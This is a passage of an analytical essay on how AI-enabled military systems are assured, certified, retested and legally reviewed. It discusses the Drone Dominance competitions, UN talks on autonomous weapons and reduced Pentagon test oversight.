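In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, set out a procedure for the American military. The procedure's main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve the intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims, gather evidence for each, and obtain stakeholders' acceptance. After fielding, the assurance holds only while the system stays within scope, remains effective and carries acceptable risks.

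One advantage is that the evidence is collected in one place. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes separate safety and security reviews but is still dangerous. The safety board approves its mechanical parts without knowing that a doctored sensor feed could make it swerve, and the security team checks the software for ordinary weaknesses but never tries such a feed.

The phrase "within its defined scope" is also a weak point, because a developer can narrow the scope until the claim is true but nearly useless. An aircraft that works only in daylight, without jamming, against tanks in the open could have a flawless assurance case. The framework sets no required level of performance or risk, and the developers set the protocols for accepting the case. An independent reviewer should therefore check the scope against the mission before reading the evidence.

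The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases in its guidebook on autonomous systems, but warns that they take time, become intricate and make overall confidence hard to calculate. The 66 per cent above illustrates this last difficulty, because it came from multiplying four guesses together. A table full of evidence would not make that multiplication more reliable.

### Certifying one task at a time

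Task-based certification permits a system to do only the tasks for which it has been shown to be trustworthy. The Department of Defense compares this to how armed forces qualify human operators, and expects the list of permitted tasks to grow as the system matures.

Suppose the battalion requires an 80 per cent success rate, and testers certify a task only if the results show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets that rate. The results in this example are hypothetical.

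| Task | Successes | Measured rate | Rate supported at 95% confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search farmland by day | 59 of 60 | 98% | at least 92% | Certify |
| Search farmland at night | 27 of 30 | 90% | at least 76% | Withhold |
| Search a town by day | 12 of 20 | 60% | at least 39% | Withhold |
| Direct artillery | no runs | – | none | Withhold |

The measured success rate for the night search is well above the requirement, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a true rate below 80 per cent. Seven more successes in a row would be enough. However, testers who keep flying until the result passes will eventually certify some aircraft that don't meet the requirement, so they should fix the number of runs beforehand.

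Testers should also define the tasks beforehand. Suppose the 30 night runs consist of 18 without jamming, all successful, and 12 with jamming, of which 9 succeeded. The 18 runs support a success rate of at least 85 per cent, so the testers could certify night searches where there is no jamming. Dividing the runs this way is sensible because engineers have reason to expect jamming to affect performance. But if testers try enough ways of dividing the results, such as by moon, wind or operator, some group will pass by luck.

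Certification differs from experimentation, which the Department of Defense describes as a process of discovery. An experiment's criteria may be loose and change along the way, which suits a team exploring what a new drone can do. But the results are poor grounds for certifying the drone, because nobody fixed in advance what would count as failure.

### When to test again

Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes to the system and whenever someone identifies a risk that nobody anticipated. For the notional aircraft, the main triggers and some reasonable responses would be:

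| Trigger | Why the old results may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Retraining can change answers anywhere in the envelope | Withheld test data, stored boundary scenarios and a sample of every certified task |
| New sensor | The recogniser receives pictures unlike those it trained on | Recognition in all light and weather, and the self-test |
| New theatre | Ground, traffic and buildings differ | Live runs on similar ground |
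| Changed enemy | The opponent no longer behaves as in the scenarios | Scenarios with the new tactic or equipment |
| Drifting input data | Conditions have moved away from those in the tests | Whatever the drift affects, once someone has found its cause |

CNAS warns of "hidden AI", learned components that users and testers don't know about, and wants contracts to require developers to disclose them. Without such a clause, a new version of the camera software could reach units as routine maintenance even though it contains a retrained component.

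Drift is the hardest trigger to notice because nothing happens on a particular date. The aircraft's success rate is hard to track in war because nobody tells the crew about the tanks it missed. Scouts discover a false report when they arrive and find a tractor, but a unit may learn of a miss only when the tank attacks, if at all. Units can instead monitor the inputs, which doesn't require knowing where the tanks were. Suppose 10 per cent of the test flights produced mostly low-contrast pictures, and 12 of the last 40 flights over the valley did so. If nothing had changed, the chance of 12 or more would be less than 1 in 2,000. The true chance is higher because flights in the same week share the same weather, but somebody should still investigate.

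If a developer updates the software every week, a test programme that needs a month can't finish testing one version before the next arrives. The programme could send units a new version once a quarter and test the versions in between only in simulation. It could also plot failures over successive versions to predict when the system will be good enough, a method the Department of Defense borrows from reliability engineering. According to the department's guidebook, most such models do not account for changes in the environment, so improvement in one theatre is little evidence of how the system will perform in the next.

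### Legal reviews

A legal weapons review assesses whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires parties to the protocol to determine this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

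The notional aircraft is unarmed, but suppose the army buys a version that attacks the vehicles it recognises. Lawyers have to determine, among other things, whether its users can direct it at military objectives or it strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. They need the testers to tell them how often, and in what conditions, it mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank.

The law sets no acceptable error rate, and, as with Patriot's alarms, an error rate means little unless the mix of traffic is known. If the aircraft attacks 90 per cent of the tanks it flies over and 2 per cent of the lorries, and it flies over three lorries for every tank, about 6 per cent of its attacks will be on lorries. On a road full of refugees, with 50 lorries for every tank, more than half of its attacks will be on lorries. A lawyer could reasonably approve the weapon for an evacuated front line and rule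 it out near that road, so the legal opinion would depend on limits on the weapon's use.

The review covers the weapon's expected use, not any particular attack, which the commander still has to judge. A retrained recogniser may need a new review as well as new tests.

According to Kapusta and colleagues, safety engineers describe risk in terms of hazards and mishaps, while legal and ethics offices describe it in terms of compliance with directives. A lawyer can learn little from a test result such as "92 per cent at 95 per cent confidence" until someone explains what happens in the other cases.

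### The United Nations talks

States discuss rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. The texts they have agreed are general. Guiding principles from 2019 make risk assessment and mitigation part of the weapons' design, development, testing and deployment. A 2023 report by the convention's group of governmental experts calls for limits, where necessary, on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operation. Such limits would fit easily into an envelope document, but neither text specifies how many test runs are needed or what error rate is acceptable.

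The convention's November 2026 review conference did not fill this gap. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the parties gave the governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The parties have yet to negotiate any standard for testing.

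The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would give test evidence a larger legal role, but negotiators would have to define "unpredictable". The armed aircraft might be predictable over farmland by day and unpredictable in a town at night. A ban on any weapon that is unpredictable somewhere would cover nearly every weapon with a learned component. Negotiators could instead ban only unpredictable use, but applying that ban would depend on which conditions had been tested and on whether armed forces obey their limits, which outsiders would struggle to verify.

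### Competition and combat as evidence

Some Pentagon officials want to rely less on formal tests and more on performance. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced Project Agincourt to create a command for autonomous warfare. In an October letter quoted by MeriTalk, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

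West and Strasiser's argument has strengths. An enemy adapts in weeks, and soldiers without drones also run a risk, which test reports don't record. They want commanders in Europe and the Pacific to choose different systems, which could help match the evidence to the place of use if each theatre collects its own. The obvious objection is that competitions and combat produce selective evidence, and combat produces it only after soldiers have taken the risk.

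Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme to buy cheap one-way attack drones, runs competitions called Gauntlets. Its manager, Travis Metz, told senators that the Pentagon was buying on the basis of live evaluation by military operators and no longer on "paper requirements", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* (Zoldi) describes the first Gauntlet, and *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives the results of the second.

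| | Gauntlet 1, Fort Benning | Gauntlet 2, Fort Carson |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February–March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Competitors | 25 companies | 19 companies with 23 designs |
| Flights | about 800 | 1,858 |
| Average flights | 32 per company | 81 per design |
| Long-distance result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | all 11 designs reached 15 km |
| Planned purchase | about 30,000 drones | about 60,000 drones |

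Eighty-one flights per design is a lot for operational testing, and soldiers flew the drones. The apparent leap in long-distance reliability rests on two results that count different things. A design with dozens of flights may count as having "made it" if it reaches 15 kilometres once, whereas 24 per cent seems to be a share of individual drones. Weaker designs had also dropped out. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* reports that 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying round in June. At Fort Benning, pine trees had also interfered with the radio links. The drones probably did improve, but these two figures don't show by how much.

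The Gauntlet 1 rankings are less precise than they look. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) gives the top three scores as 99.3, 87.5 and 80.3 out of 100. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* explains that the scores combine flight performance with soldiers' ratings and the company's industrial capacity. That makes sense for choosing a supplier, but a drone can rank higher because its maker has a better factory, which doesn't help a soldier decide whether to trust it. Even if the scores were simple success rates over 32 flights each, the gap between second and third place would be smaller than its standard error of about 9 points, so luck could easily have produced it.

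Metz called the leaderboard a "snapshot" of how the invited companies did in those missions, according to Tech Times. The missions left out much of the expected threat. DroneXL (2026) describes GPS denial and communications jamming as additions for the second phase. At Fort Carson, the drones faced electronic warfare in separate lanes, according to ExecutiveGov. If the jamming stayed in those lanes, the trials would have shown little about whether a drone can find a target at night while an enemy jams it.

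Combat experience had given Ukraine a good defence against jamming before the American trials made jamming a major part of the test. The Ukrainian design that won Gauntlet 1, one of those trials, trails up to 20 kilometres of optical fibre, so an enemy has no radio link to jam.

Combat figures are harder to interpret. Senator Jack Reed told the same hearing that drones now cause more than half of all casualties in Ukraine, and Zoldi reports that the country will make five to six million similar drones this year. These figures show that drones matter, but not that a given drone is likely to work, because five million drones that succeed one time in twenty would still hit 250,000 targets.

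The record also tends to leave out failures. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses contact with 40 before they see a target, and hits with 45 of the rest. A developer who studies only the attack videos will calculate a success rate of 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent, when only 45 per cent of the drones launched hit a target. Units could correct this by logging every launch, though crews under fire may not have time.

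For very rare failures, however, combat may be the only source of enough data. To show that a drone attacks its own side less than once in 1,000 flights, testers would need about 3,000 flights without such an accident. A fleet of 60,000 drones, each flying once, would provide enough flights, but if the rate were one in 1,000, there would be about 60 accidents.

Buying a cheap drone on the basis of competition results seems reasonable if a soldier aims it. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports an order of 14,000 drones from Neros, whose winning design can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. The operator decides what to attack, which limits the harm from poor target recognition. The competitions so far offer little evidence about weapons that select their own targets, and waiting for combat to supply it would mean that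 the first errors harm friendly soldiers and civilians.

Independent testing need not hold up purchases either. The winners of Gauntlet 1 had five months to deliver. By early June, Neros had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, but the nine other companies with orders had shipped only about 560 between them. A test agency could have used early deliveries to fly the 299 runs needed for a 1 per cent claim while the factories built the rest. CNAS also suggests adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose crashes put fewer lives at risk. This would speed up the tests without making them less independent.

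### The state of American oversight

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the American office best placed to check such evidence, has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and promised to improve the forces' "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". Military Times (2026) reports these details from an audit published on 30 June 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress.

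Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The office oversaw 173 programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 265 in 2024, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. Staff told the GAO that they now covered programmes outside their background, and pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which is among the main threats to small drones.

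Rapid programmes get the least scrutiny. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for new equipment. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a confirmed case and made no formal recommendations.

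Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to take more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce risk in operations. That can work if buying faster gets soldiers better equipment. It can also shift risk from the programme office to the soldiers, and an independent test is one of the few ways to find out which has happened.

A second GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, looked at AI projects directly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes a survey of ten officials, each working on a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Without monitoring, a unit is unlikely to notice if the data drifts. Ten projects are too few to represent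 more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

In January Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". By February, the division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The Pentagon agreed to address the understaffing and clarify the oversight office's duties, but had done neither by 22 October.

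Outsiders could check part of that argument by comparing the faults that independent tests found with the time the tests took. The test office's annual reports would be the natural source, but Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the office has removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August to demand an explanation.
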